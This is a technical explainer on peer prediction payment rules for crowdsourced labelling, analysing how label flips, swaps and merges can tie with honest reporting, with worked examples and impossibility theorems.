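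Four images are enough for the guarantee, but the payments are very noisy. With four images, each group's determinant is 1, 0 or −1, and so the payment is also 1, 0 or −1. Under the running prior, two honest labellers earn nothing about 92% of the time and 0.038 on average. A payer who wants labellers to notice the reward for looking at the images will need larger batches.

Kong illustrates the rule with 11 yes-or-no questions, which the payer divides into two groups. The two people's answers are negatively correlated, and the determinants of the two groups' answer tables are −6 and −4, so the payment is −6 × −4 = 24. If one person reversed every answer, two rows or columns of each table would swap and the determinants would become 6 and 4, but the payment would still be 24. Reversing every answer leaves the payment unchanged for any set of answers, not just on average. In Kong's interpretation,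 the two people honestly disagree, and the example shows that neither could gain by reversing answers to match the other. The same numbers could also come from two people who agree, if one of them reverses every answer.

### The proof, and how the flip escapes it

The proof that honesty is dominant under the determinant rule takes only a few lines when there are two labels. As before, Alice answers "no" with probability x₁ when she sees no violence and x₂ when she sees violence. Her strategy can be written as a table with one row for each signal:

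| Alice sees | Reports "no" | Reports "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| no violence | x₁ | 1 − x₁ |
| violence | x₂ | 1 − x₂ |

The determinant of this table is x₁(1 − x₂) − x₂(1 − x₁) = x₁ − x₂ = a.

Let D be the determinant of the table that pairs Alice's signals with Bob's reports. It depends on Bob's strategy, but not on hers. The probability that she reports "no" and he gives a particular answer is a weighted sum of the probabilities that she sees each signal and he gives that answer, with weights x₁ and x₂. The table of both people's reports is therefore a matrix product. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so this table has determinant aD, and Alice's expected payment is proportional to a²D².

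Since x₁ and x₂ are probabilities, a lies between −1 and 1, so a²D² can't exceed D², which is what Alice gets by being honest. This holds whatever strategy Bob uses, so honesty is dominant.

Honesty is strictly better than another strategy only if D is not zero and a² is less than 1 under that strategy. Since a² equals 1 only for honesty (a = 1) and the flip (a = −1), honesty is strictly better than every other strategy except the flip when D is not zero. Kong proves the equivalent result for any number of labels, where the exceptions are the one-to-one relabellings.

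If Bob ignores the images, D is zero and Alice earns nothing no matter what she does, so dominance in this sense gives her no reason to look if she expects Bob not to. Kong leaves effort out of the main analysis, but notes that when looking takes effort, each labeller must believe that enough others will look.

Squaring also increases the penalty for partial misreporting. Someone who is honest on 80% of images and flips the labels on the rest has a = 0.6. With an honest peer, she earns 60% of the honest payment under the agreement rule or estimated CA, but only 36% under the determinant rule. She therefore loses much more by flipping one label in five than by flipping all of them, which doesn't reduce her payment.

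The proof also assumes that Alice uses the same strategy on every image. Under the agreement rule, shuffling makes a changing strategy equivalent to its average. That argument works only when payments are linear in the frequencies of the report pairs. The determinant rule's payments are not linear, so Kong has to assume this consistency. The proof further assumes that labellers have only as many possible signals as there are labels. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* examines the determinant rule when labellers have more possible signals than labels, and finds limits like those of the agreement rule, in that the payer has little control over where labellers draw the line between "yes" and "no".

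Kong suggests also using these payments to rank labellers when nobody knows the right answers. If at least three labellers are informative and their errors are independent given the truth, the difference between two people's expected payments is proportional to the difference in their quality scores. A person's score is the squared determinant of the table pairing their reports with the truth. Suppose half the images are violent. Someone who labels 90% of all the images correctly has a determinant of 0.2 and a score of 0.04, while someone who labels 70% correctly has a determinant of 0.1 and a score of 0.01. But a careful labeller who swaps the two labels, and is therefore wrong 90% of the time, has a determinant of −0.2 and also scores 0.04. Choosing labellers by this ranking would favour this person over the one who is right 70% of the time.

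### Fixed, pooled or estimated per pair

To find out how a rule treats a lone flipper, an auditor should ask where its match table comes from. The determinant rule and mutual-information payments have no explicit table, but they use only the pair's own reports and discard the sign of the correlation, which has the same effect as estimating a table for each pair. The expected payments for the running prior are:

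| Rule | Both honest | One flips | Both flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rule (fixed table) | +0.195 | −0.195 | +0.195 |
| CA estimated from the pair's reports | +0.195 | +0.195 | +0.195 |
| Mutual information (absolute differences) | +0.39 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Determinant rule (normalised) | +0.0095 | +0.0095 | +0.0095 |

With a *fixed* table, as under the agreement rule, flippers lose money as long as they are in the minority. Witt and colleagues, whose rule also uses a fixed table, extend this to any number of labels. If a share λ of the group applies the same swap, honest labellers out-earn those who swap by an amount proportional to 1 − 2λ. But honest people with unusual tastes lose money in the same way.

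If the table is estimated *per pair*, people with opposite tastes can be honest without losing money, but a flipper can also keep flipping without losing money. If 20% of the group flips, everyone still earns 0.195, so nobody has a financial reason to change. A flipper doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, and the company can end up with labels in two opposite conventions.

The third option is to *pool* all labellers' reports into one table. Descriptions of CA don't always make clear whether the payer does this. Witt and colleagues write that the server estimates the table from all clients' joint reports, but when they calculate the computation required, they count a separate table for every pair. The two procedures treat a lone flipper in opposite ways.

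In a large group, pooling works almost like a fixed table. Reports are positively correlated between two honest labellers or two flippers, and negatively correlated only in mixed pairs. If most people are honest, mixed pairs are the minority, so the pooled table matches identical labels and a lone flipper loses 0.195 per bonus task.

In a small group, an honest majority may not be enough to make the table match the right labels. Suppose the payer averages the delta matrices of all pairs, and one of three labellers flips. One pair is honest and two are mixed, so the average has the wrong sign and the table matches "yes" with "no". The flipper then earns 0.195 with either peer. Each honest labeller earns 0.195 with the flipper but loses 0.195 with the other honest one, for an average of zero. With four labellers and one flipper, the three honest pairs and three mixed pairs cancel out, so chance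 determines which labels the table matches. With five or more labellers, the table is correct despite a single flipper. In a group of ten it is correct with up to three flippers but not with four, and in a group of a hundred it is correct with up to 44.

Pooling also removes the benefit for people with opposite tastes. Shnayder and colleagues note that CA can handle differences between labellers only if every pair has the same pattern of positive and negative delta entries. If 20% of restaurant reviewers like what the others dislike, a pooled table makes them lose 0.117 per bonus task when they report honestly, and they could earn that amount by flipping their labels.

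A payer who keeps a per-pair rule can still look for individual labellers who flip their labels, because the payer can compute the sign of each correlation from the reports, even though the payment doesn't depend on it. In a large group of mostly honest labellers, a flipper's reports correlate negatively with almost everyone else's. With only two labellers, the payer can tell from a negative correlation that their reports conflict, but not which of them is flipping or whether they just see things differently.

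## Checking a rule with three or more labels

With two labels, the flip is the only dishonest relabelling, but L labels allow L! relabellings, counting the honest one. That is 6 for three labels, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Labellers can also *merge* labels, using one label for two different signals. With two labels, merging means always giving the same answer, which earns nothing under the agreement rule. With three or more, merged reports still contain information, and some rules pay more for them than for honest reports.

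### Apes, monkeys and leopards

Suppose Alice and Bob label each animal photo "ape", "monkey" or "leopard". They seldom mistake a leopard for anything else, but they often confuse apes with monkeys. Their signals have these joint probabilities:

| Alice sees | Bob sees ape | Bob sees monkey | Bob sees leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ape | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| monkey | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| leopard | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

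Each labeller sees an ape in 30% of photos, a monkey in 30% and a leopard in 40%. Subtracting the probabilities under independence gives the delta matrix:

| Alice sees | Bob sees ape | Bob sees monkey | Bob sees leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ape | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| monkey | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| leopard | −0.09 | −0.09 | +0.18 |

When Alice sees an ape, Bob sees a monkey 40% of the time instead of the usual 30%, so the entry for ape and monkey is positive.

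Under the agreement rule, honest labellers earn 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.30 per bonus task. If Alice alone swaps "ape" and "monkey", her reports match Bob's when one of them sees an ape and the other a monkey, or when both see a leopard, so she earns 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.24. If both write "ape" for every ape and every monkey, they earn the sum of all five positive entries, which is 0.36.

Correlated agreement (CA) with the true match table counts "ape" and "monkey" as a match, so it pays 0.36 in all three cases. Under the determinant rule, Alice's swap exchanges two rows of the joint table, which changes the determinant from 0.0027 to −0.0027 but leaves its square the same. Merging leaves one row empty, so the determinant is zero.

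| Rule | Both honest | Alice alone swaps | Both merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rule | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| CA (true table) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Determinant rule (size of determinant) | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0 |

Under the agreement rule, merging pays 20% more than honesty, but only if both labellers do it. A labeller who merges alone earns 0.27, so honesty is still an equilibrium. Under CA, Alice can merge alone and still earn 0.36, and she no longer has to tell apes from monkeys. This can be worse for the payer than a swap, because anyone who discovers a consistent swap can undo it by renaming the labels, but nobody can separate merged labels afterwards.

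### The permutation check

For any rule with a fixed match table, an auditor can find the missed swaps as follows:

1. Write down the match table, with a row for each of Alice's labels, a column for each of Bob's, and a 1 wherever two labels count as a match.
2. Choose a relabelling for Alice and one for Bob. Replace each signal's row with the row for the label Alice would report, then rearrange the columns in the same way for Bob.
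3. If the new table is identical to the old one, the rule misses this pair of relabellings. Every pair of signals gets the same score as before, so the payment is the same on any set of photos.
4. If the table has changed, add up the delta entries wherever the new table has a 1, and compare the total with the honest payment.

Under CA with the true table, step 4 is unnecessary if no delta entry is zero. Honest labellers already collect every positive entry and no negative ones, so any change to the table lowers their pay. Other match tables need step 4, because labellers could earn more with a changed table than by being honest. This happens under the agreement rule when two reviewers have opposite tastes and one of them reverses every answer.

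In the animal example, the CA table is:

| | "ape" | "monkey" | "leopard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ape" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "monkey" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "leopard" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are identical, so Alice can swap them without changing the table. Bob can swap the first two columns for the same reason. But swapping "ape" with "leopard" changes the table, even if both labellers do it. Their pay falls to 0.12, because the table gives "ape" a second matching label and "leopard" none.

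There are six shared relabellings, and 36 combinations if Alice and Bob choose separately. The number that earn the honest payment, including honesty itself, depends on the rule:

| Rule | Shared relabellings that tie (of 6) | All combinations that tie (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rule | 6 | 6 |
| CA, true table fixed in advance | 2 | 4 |
| CA, table estimated from the pair's reports | 6 | 36 |
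| Determinant rule | 6 | 36 |

The third row assumes the payer has many photos and computes each labeller's label frequencies separately, so the estimated table changes with the reports.

Two shortcuts help when there are many labels. Identical rows or columns show which swaps one labeller can make among honest peers. Counting the 1s in each row narrows down the possible shared relabellings, because a label can only replace another with the same count.

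Shnayder and colleagues give an example in which evaluators grade essays from one to five, and each grade is positively correlated with itself and its neighbours. The top and bottom grades have two 1s in their rows, and the others have three. Of the 120 shared relabellings, only honest reporting and a complete reversal of the scale leave the table unchanged. Under CA, evaluators who all reverse the scale, giving the best essays a one and the worst a five, therefore earn the same as they would by reporting honestly. If only one evaluator reverses the scale, that evaluator earns less.

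### Clustered signals and paired permutations

Shnayder and colleagues identify two ways that signals can create ties under CA. Signals are *clustered* if two rows or two columns of the true match table are identical, as for apes and monkeys. A distribution has *paired permutations* if Alice and Bob can apply two different relabellings that together leave the table unchanged. One of these relabellings can be honest reporting, so clustered signals always produce paired permutations.

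By the first of their two lemmas, if no delta entry is zero, a strategy that is not a relabelling can earn as much as honesty only if there are clustered signals. For example, if the rows for "ape" and "monkey" are identical, an honest Bob's reports match either label equally often, so Alice can use one label for both animals without earning less.

For the other direction, suppose no signals are clustered and Alice reports the same label for two different signals. The two signals' rows differ, so one of Bob's signals is positively correlated with the first and negatively correlated with the second. Whatever Bob reports for it, the payer sees the same pair of reports in both cases. If this pair counts as a match, the labellers collect a negative entry, and if it doesn't, they miss a positive one. Either way, they earn less than they would by reporting honestly.

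By the second lemma, labellers who use two different relabellings can earn the honest payment only if the distribution has paired permutations. Every pair of signals keeps its score if the relabellings leave the table unchanged, but changing even one cell makes the labellers lose a positive entry or gain a negative one.

Paired permutations can exist without clusters. Suppose Alice and Bob judge whether photos face north, east, south or west, and each direction is positively correlated with itself and its two neighbours but negatively correlated with its opposite. No two rows of signs are identical. But if Alice swaps north with east while Bob swaps south with west, every positively correlated pair of signals still produces a positively correlated pair of reports, and every opposite pair still produces opposite reports. Either labeller would lose money by swapping while the other was honest.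 Two people are unlikely to choose this combination by accident, but they could agree on it.

Both lemmas require every delta entry to be non-zero. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) gives an example that breaks this condition. Two reviewers grade papers "reject", "neutral" or "accept", and half the papers are good. A good paper gets these grades with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a bad one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. "Neutral" is equally likely for good and bad papers, so every delta entry in its row and column is zero. No two rows of the match table are identical, yet under CA a reviewer can turn every "neutral" into "accept" without losing money.

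### When only identical labels match

The agreement rule is safe from merging if the signals satisfy the *categorical condition*, which means that seeing a label makes the same label more likely for a peer and every other label less likely. The delta matrix then has positive entries on its diagonal and negative entries everywhere else, so CA with the true table is the same as the agreement rule.

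Shnayder and colleagues proved that the agreement rule is strongly truthful under this condition. Honest labellers earn the sum of the diagonal entries. If Alice and Bob apply different relabellings, they miss at least one diagonal entry, and if they merge two labels, they add negative entries. The converse also holds when the delta matrix is symmetric. If the entry for two different labels is positive, labellers gain by merging them. If a diagonal entry is negative, another entry in its row must be positive because the row sums to zero, so labellers again gain by merging that entry's two labels.

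The condition holds if each labeller sees the true label with a probability better than chance and, when wrong, is equally likely to see any of the other labels. Shnayder and colleagues expect this to be roughly true of a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks. If three labels are equally common and labellers independently see the right one 80% of the time, honest labellers earn about 0.33 per bonus task. The condition fails when some mistakes are much more likely than others, as when labellers confuse apes with monkeys. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that it holds for ImageNet, an image classification challenge with 1,000 labels, many of them similar.

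A test of how often the rule holds in practice used 325,523 assessments that students on a large online course platform had made of one another's work. The assessments covered 104 questions from 17 courses, with up to five possible grades per question. One question asked how well a student had presented their ideas, with zero points for hardly any style, one for a communicative style and two for strong, flowing writing.

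The categorical condition held for about a third of the questions with three grades, and for none of those with four or five. On average, students tended to agree on a grade, but with four or five grades, neighbouring grades were also positively correlated. Students paid under the agreement rule could therefore have earned more by merging neighbouring grades. CA would have removed that gain, but in about half of the questions the signals were clustered, so a student could still have merged two grades without losing money.

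These figures depend on the signs of estimated delta entries. With an average of about 3,100 assessments per question, some entries close to zero may have the wrong sign. Shnayder and colleagues also had only the students' reports, which they assumed were close to what the students really thought.

Later designs rely on the condition or a similar one. For tasks with different priors, Mandal and colleagues require positive diagonal entries for every task, but the other entries must be negative only on average across tasks. In federated learning, Witt and colleagues assume the full condition so they can reward identical labels without estimating a table. They note that clients with very different training data can still satisfy it, because it applies to the trained models' predictions. An auditor should therefore check which labels the models confuse.

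### Catching swaps or discouraging merging

CA misses the ape–monkey swap because it uses only the signs of the delta matrix. Shnayder and colleagues considered rules that use only these signs but can give each pair of labels its own score. They proved that if CA is not strongly truthful for a prior with no zero delta entries, none of these rules is either.

To see why, suppose a second prior exchanges the 0.06 and 0.03 entries for apes and monkeys. When one labeller sees an ape, the other is now more likely to see a monkey than an ape. The signs in the delta matrix are the same under both priors, so the rule uses the same scores. But honest reports under the second prior have the same delta matrix as reports under the first when one labeller swaps "ape" and "monkey". So a rule that pays more for honesty than for the swap under the first prior must do the opposite under the second.

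A payer could reasonably object that the second prior is implausible, since two people looking at an ape should agree more often than that. This payer could give full credit for identical labels and only partial credit when one labeller says "ape" and the other "monkey". The expected payments would be:

| Credit for an ape–monkey pair | Both honest | Alice alone swaps | Both merge |
|---|---|---|---|
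| 0 (agreement rule) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 (CA) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

In every row, the honest payment is exactly halfway between the other two. Raising the credit makes merging less attractive and swapping more attractive by the same amount.

No other score table escapes this. Shnayder and colleagues proved it for a family of three-label distributions that includes this one, even if the payer knows the delta matrix exactly. Let g be the sum of the scores for ape–ape and monkey–monkey, minus the sum of the two scores for mixed ape–monkey reports. In the animal example:

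- Honesty earns 0.03g more than Alice's swap.
- Honesty earns 0.03g less than the average of two mergers, one in which both labellers call all these animals "ape" and one in which both call them "monkey".

The scores involving leopards cancel in both comparisons. Honesty pays more than the swap only if g is positive, but then at least one of the mergers pays more than honesty.

The proof applies to rules that use one score table for both bonus and penalty tasks. Schoenebeck and Yu's rules use different scores for the two. The payer needs to know, for each pair of labels, the ratio r of its joint probability to its probability under independence. One version adds 2(r − 1) for the reports on the bonus task and subtracts r² − 1 for those on the penalty tasks:

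| Pair of reports | r | Added on the bonus task | Subtracted on the penalty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ape–ape or monkey–monkey | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| ape–monkey | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| ape or monkey with leopard | 0.25 | −1.50 | −0.94 |
| leopard–leopard | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.52 |

Honest labellers earn 0.5725 on average, compared with 0.5525 if both merge apes and monkeys and 0.5325 if Alice alone swaps them. Merging no longer earns more than honest labelling because labellers who merge say "ape" for 60% of photos, so their reports on unrelated photos are both "ape" 36% of the time instead of 9%, and each such pair reduces the reward by 1.78.

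Schoenebeck and Yu also show that a pair of relabellings, one for each labeller, ties with honesty only if it leaves the table of bonus scores unchanged. In this example, the only dishonest pair that does so is the one where both labellers swap "ape" and "monkey". But the payer has to know the ratios in advance. If the payer estimates them from the reports, all shared relabellings tie again, as they must under any rule that relies only on reports.

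### Discouraging merging without knowing the prior

The determinant rule discourages merging without any such knowledge, but it does not detect any relabelling. Kong showed that it needs at least two photos per label, so six for three labels and ten for five. With six photos, honest labellers in the animal example earn nothing in more than 99% of cases, and about 0.00026 on average.

The rule also pays nothing if the determinant of the joint table is zero. This happens in the example of the two paper reviewers, who earn nothing on average even when honest because their grades are related only through whether the paper is good or bad. In general, with three or more labels, the determinant is zero if a hidden yes-or-no fact explains all the correlation between two people's signals.

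Aznag and colleagues propose a different measure of mutual information, based on the quadratic scoring rule, that avoids this problem. This measure falls whenever a labeller's misreporting changes what her reports reveal about her peer's signals. It therefore penalises merging "ape" and "monkey" when the peer is honest, but not swapping them. The payer can estimate it with fewer than three tasks on average, but the number of tasks must be random because no fixed number gives an unbiased estimate.

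Frongillo found that, with three or more labels, the determinant rule also lets a labeller use different relabellings in the two groups of tasks without losing money, provided that both take an even number of two-label swaps or both take an odd number. Alice could be honest in one group and rotate the labels in the other, calling apes "monkey", monkeys "leopard" and leopards "ape". The payer would then receive two labelling conventions from the same person. To prevent this, the payer can divide the photos into groups at random after collecting the reports.

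If the payer doesn't need to distinguish apes from monkeys, it is simpler to offer only "primate" and "leopard". Honest labellers then earn 0.36 under the agreement rule, and a labeller who is the only one to swap the two labels loses 0.36. For judgements of degree, *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* instead suggests collecting "low", "medium" and "high" under CA and converting them to two labels afterwards. In its bell-curve example, this gives the payer more choice over where to draw the line between the two labels than asking for them directly.

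## What no payment based on reports can do

Under every detail-free rule described so far, labellers who all apply the same swap earn as much as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a different formula cannot solve this problem. If honesty is an equilibrium of a rule and the payer knows nothing about the prior, then some relabelling pays at least as much as honesty under at least one prior that might have produced the signals.

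### The proof for two labels

Suppose that some rule did always pay two honest labellers more than two who flip. Let Q be the running prior, and let Q′ be the same prior with the labels exchanged, so that both labellers see violence in 40% of images and neither does in 30%. Each combination of prior and strategy gives these reports:

| Prior | Strategy | Both say "no" | Both say "yes" | Each kind of disagreement |
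|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | honest | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Q | flip | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Q′ | honest | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Q′ | flip | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Flipping under Q produces the same reports as honesty under Q′, and flipping under Q′ produces the same reports as honesty under Q. The payer sees only the reports, so the average payments must be the same too. Write H for the average payment to honest labellers and F for the average payment to flippers. Then:

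H(Q) > F(Q) = H(Q′) > F(Q′) = H(Q)

The inequalities come from the assumption that honesty always pays more, and the equalities come from the table. Together they imply that H(Q) is greater than itself, which is impossible, so no such rule exists.

The proof works for any payment formula. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the images are independent and the two sets of reports have the same distribution on each one. Adding labellers or paying by lottery doesn't help either.

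If a rule never pays the flip more than honesty, each ">" in the chain becomes "≥". The chain still begins and ends at H(Q), so all the payments in it must be equal. A payer who knows nothing about the prior can therefore choose either a rule that pays honesty and the flip equally under every prior, as the agreement rule does, or one that pays honesty more under some priors and the flip more under others.

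A rule of the second kind is easy to build. Take the agreement rule and give each labeller an extra 0.1 whenever their peer answers "no". Honesty is still an equilibrium, because nobody can affect their own extra payment. Under Q, honest labellers say "no" to 55% of images and earn 0.195 + 0.055 = 0.250, while flippers say "no" to 45% and earn 0.240. Under Q′, honest labellers earn 0.240 and flippers earn 0.250. The rule therefore favours honesty if most images are harmless, and the flip by the same margin if most are violent. The theorem allows such rules, but a payer must know something about the prior to choose the right one.

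### Why the flip remains an equilibrium

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that if a payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium under every prior, it cannot even make the flip unstable, so someone who expected everyone else to flip would not do better by being honest.

Suppose the signals come from Q, Bob flips, and Alice sees violence. Bob also sees violence with probability 0.30/0.45, so she expects him to say "no" with probability 0.67. Now suppose the signals come from Q′, Bob is honest, and Alice sees no violence. Bob also sees none with probability 0.30/0.45, so she again expects him to say "no" with probability 0.67.

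Each possible answer therefore earns her the same on average in the first situation as in the second. In the second, honesty is her best strategy, so "no" is her best answer. It must also be her best answer in the first, where she has seen violence and "no" is the flipped report. The same reasoning applies when she sees no violence under Q. Flipping is therefore her best response to Bob's flipping, and the flip is a strict equilibrium under Q because honesty is one under Q′.

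### More than two labels

With more labels, the proof may need more than two priors. Suppose all labellers in the animal example rotate the labels, calling apes "monkey", monkeys "leopard" and leopards "ape". Rotating the animals in the prior the same way gives a second prior, in which apes are the most common animal instead of leopards. Another rotation gives a third, in which monkeys are most common, and one more restores the original.

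Rotating the labels under each of these priors produces the same reports as honesty under the next. If honesty always paid more than rotating the labels, the honest payment would have to fall at each of the three steps and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

Repeating any relabelling enough times restores the original labels, so the argument covers every relabelling. With five labels, this takes at most six repetitions. The only exceptions are trivial rules under which an honest report doesn't depend on the signal, for example because the payer accepts only one answer.

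The proof doesn't depend on the labels' ordinary meanings either. It still holds if any other strategy replaces honesty, so a payer who wanted everyone to rotate the labels would face the same limit.

### One labeller relabelling alone

If the payer doesn't know whether the labellers are interchangeable, Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem also covers cases where each labeller applies a different swap. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, studied a single labeller, Alice, whose peers are honest. They represent the payer's knowledge as the set of priors the payer considers possible. If that set contains both a prior and the same prior with only Alice's labels exchanged, no rule can make honesty a strict equilibrium under both. The proof uses the same chain of payments, except that only Alice changes her strategy.

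An auditor can apply this by covering up the names of Alice's labels in a table of how often each of her reports occurs with each of Bob's, then checking whether the payer can still work out which of her rows is "no". This is easy for violent images, because two careful people usually agree, so her "no" is the row that mostly goes with Bob's "no". A payer for restaurant reviews can't tell which row is "no" if they allow for the possibility that Alice and Bob have opposite tastes.

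The same test explains why the agreement rule, which excludes negatively correlated signals in advance, can make a lone flipper lose money. Estimated CA and the determinant rule can only pay a lone flipper the same as for truthful reporting. CA with a known match table also passes the test if no two rows or columns of the table are identical.

Zheng and colleagues note that their argument applies only to misreporting that can be undone. If Alice merges "ape" and "monkey" by reporting both as "monkey", no second swap can separate them. The chain never returns to the original prior, so a detail-free payment such as the determinant rule can punish merging but not relabelling.

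### Asking labellers for forecasts

If the labellers know the prior and the payer doesn't, the payer could try asking them for it. Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, does something close to this. Each labeller answers a question and forecasts how the others will answer it. The payer rewards accurate forecasts, and rewards answers that turn out more common than the other labellers forecast.

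But labellers forecast what other people will *report*. If they know that everyone is swapping the labels, they can swap them in their forecasts too. Under the running prior, an honest labeller who sees violence says "yes" and forecasts that 67% of the others will say "yes". In a group that swaps labels, the same person says "no" and forecasts that 67% of the others will say "no", which is just as accurate.

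The payment for surprisingly common answers doesn't distinguish the two groups either. In the version that Kong and Schoenebeck describe, this part of Alice's score is ln(a/b), where a is the share of other people who gave her answer and b is the share that a random peer forecast. Suppose 60% of a large group see violence in an image. Alice is one of them, but her peer is not, and so expects only 27% of the others to see it. If everyone is honest, Alice says "yes" and scores ln(0.60/0.27), or about 0.79. If everyone flips their answers, 60% of the group say "no", including Alice, and her peer forecasts 27% for that answer, so she scores the same.

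Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem covers forecasts because it allows reports of any kind. A payer could ask labellers to write out the whole prior, but those who flip under Q could write Q′ instead.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, give an earlier version of the theorem for labellers who share a prior, along with a forecast-based rule that does as well as the theorem permits in one important respect. They call it the disagreement mechanism, and it has three parts:

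1. The payer rewards each labeller for an accurate forecast and deducts money if a random peer gave the same answer but a different forecast. Two honest people who saw the same thing should make the same forecast.
2. The payer splits the labellers into two groups and subtracts each group's total earnings from the other's, so the payments add up to zero.
3. Each person also receives an amount that depends on the reports of two other people. It is positive if the two gave different answers and different forecasts, and negative if they gave the same answer but different forecasts.

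The payments from the first two parts cancel out across the group, so average pay depends on the third. The payer measures how far apart two forecasts are by taking the square root of each forecast probability and adding up the squared differences. Honest labellers under the running prior forecast either 27% or 67% for "yes", which are about 0.162 apart by this measure. Two people give different answers 30% of the time, so average pay is about 0.049. If everyone always says "no" and forecasts that everyone else will too, average pay is zero. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", the forecasts for "yes" become 73% and 33%, which are just as far apart, so average pay is again about 0.049.

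Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, under some conditions on the prior, honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for the relabellings, which pay the same as honesty. People who use different strategies from one another can sometimes earn more than honest labellers, but the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

The same limit appears in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The forecasts come from separate experts, whom the payer rewards for accuracy. The paper proves only that honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium. In any equilibrium, the experts take account of how participants choose their answers, so if all participants swap two labels, the experts can reverse the swap and forecast equally well.

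### When the reports really are identical

When all clients swap the labels for cats and dogs, their reports have the same joint distribution as honest reports only if exchanging the labels leaves the prior unchanged. Some descriptions of the theorem claim too much by leaving out this condition. Witt and colleagues write that the swapped reports have a joint distribution "identical to the honest one", and they present this as a fundamental property of any peer prediction mechanism without external ground truth.

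Under the running prior, two honest labellers should both say "no" to about 400 of 1,000 images and both say "yes" to about 300. Two flippers should produce the reverse counts. Chance typically moves the gap between these counts by about 26, so a payer who knew the prior would almost never confuse the two cases. A payer who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether the counts come from flipped reports under Q or honest reports under Q′.

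Kong and colleagues proved that a payer who knows the prior can pay strictly more for honest reporting than for any other equilibrium, including the one in which everyone swaps the labels, provided that the two labels are not equally common and enough labellers take part.

Knowing the prior doesn't help if a swap leaves it unchanged, as with two equally common labels. With three or more labels, some swaps can leave the prior unchanged while others alter it. In the animal example, apes and monkeys are equally common, and labellers confuse each with leopards equally often. Exchanging "ape" and "monkey" therefore leaves every joint probability the same, so nobody could detect it from the reports. The other four dishonest shared relabellings change which label is most common, so a payer who knew the prior could detect them.

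Chen and colleagues state the limit more carefully in *Carrot and Stick*: relabelled reports are indistinguishable from honest ones unless the payer has additional knowledge of the prior. The paper has an example of each kind of prior. One of its rules pays people in a social network for giving the same answer as a friend and deducts money for giving the same answer as someone who isn't a friend. In the model behind this rule, both answers are equally common, and reversing everyone's answers leaves the distribution unchanged.

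Chen and colleagues tested the rule on real data from 1,892 users of the music service Last.fm, asking whether each user listened to a particular artist. Only 32% listened to even the most popular artist, Lady Gaga. If everyone reversed their answers, 68% would appear to listen to her. Someone who knew the site would notice the reversal, but the payments would stay the same.

### Comparisons and rankings

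The theorem applies only if the payer has to allow for the relabelled prior as well as the original. Comparison data might seem to let the payer rule out the relabelled prior, because preferences have a structure that swapped reports could violate. The rule for comparisons in *Carrot and Stick* relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if people usually prefer A to B and usually prefer B to C, they must prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C.

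Suppose people prefer tuna to salmon 60% of the time, salmon to eel 70% and tuna to eel 80%. This satisfies the condition, because 80% is more than both 60% and 70%. If everyone reverses every comparison, they appear to prefer eel to salmon 70% of the time, salmon to tuna 60% and eel to tuna 80%. The condition still holds, and it always will, because the reversal changes the order of the three items but keeps the same three probabilities.

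Checking for transitivity exposes some partial reversals. If people reverse only their comparisons of tuna and eel, they appear to prefer tuna to salmon, salmon to eel, and eel to tuna, which is a cycle. But reversing every comparison leaves the preferences transitive, so the payer can't use transitivity to rule out a complete reversal, and the theorem applies.

Whether someone who knew the prior could detect a complete reversal depends on the model of preferences. Chen and colleagues discuss two standard ones:

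- **The Mallows model** starts from a reference ranking, and any order of the items is equally likely to be the reference. The more pairs a person's ranking puts in a different order from the reference, the less likely that ranking is. Reversing both rankings leaves the number of differences unchanged, so the prior stays the same and nobody can detect the reversal.
- **The Bradley–Terry–Luce model** gives each item a quality score drawn from a common distribution, and the chance of preferring one item to another depends on the difference between their scores. A reversal has the same effect as changing the sign of every score. If the scores follow a bell curve, nothing changes. But if a few items are much better than the rest, a reversal makes it look as if a few are much worse. With enough comparisons, a payer who knew the distribution of scores could notice this.

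*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single comparisons to whole rankings. Under its proposed rule, two people each gain a point for every pair of items they rank in the same order and lose a point for every pair they don't. Suppose Alice ranks three chatbot answers A, B, C and Bob ranks them A, C, B. They agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each earns 1 point. If both reverse their rankings, they agree and disagree on the same pairs, so each still earns 1 point.

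Because this rule has no penalty tasks, people could earn the maximum by all submitting the ranking A, B, C without reading the answers. To prevent this, the payer gives each person the items in a different random order with different names. Chen and colleagues also suggest rewording chatbot answers so that people can't recognise them. They prove that, for a broad class of priors, honesty then earns strictly more than any other combination of strategies except one, in which everyone reverses their whole ranking.

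Ten items have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but with shuffling, reversing the true ranking is the only dishonest strategy that is paid as much as honesty. Most ways of coordinating on a false ranking require people to recognise particular items, but to reverse a ranking they only need to agree to list the items from worst to best.
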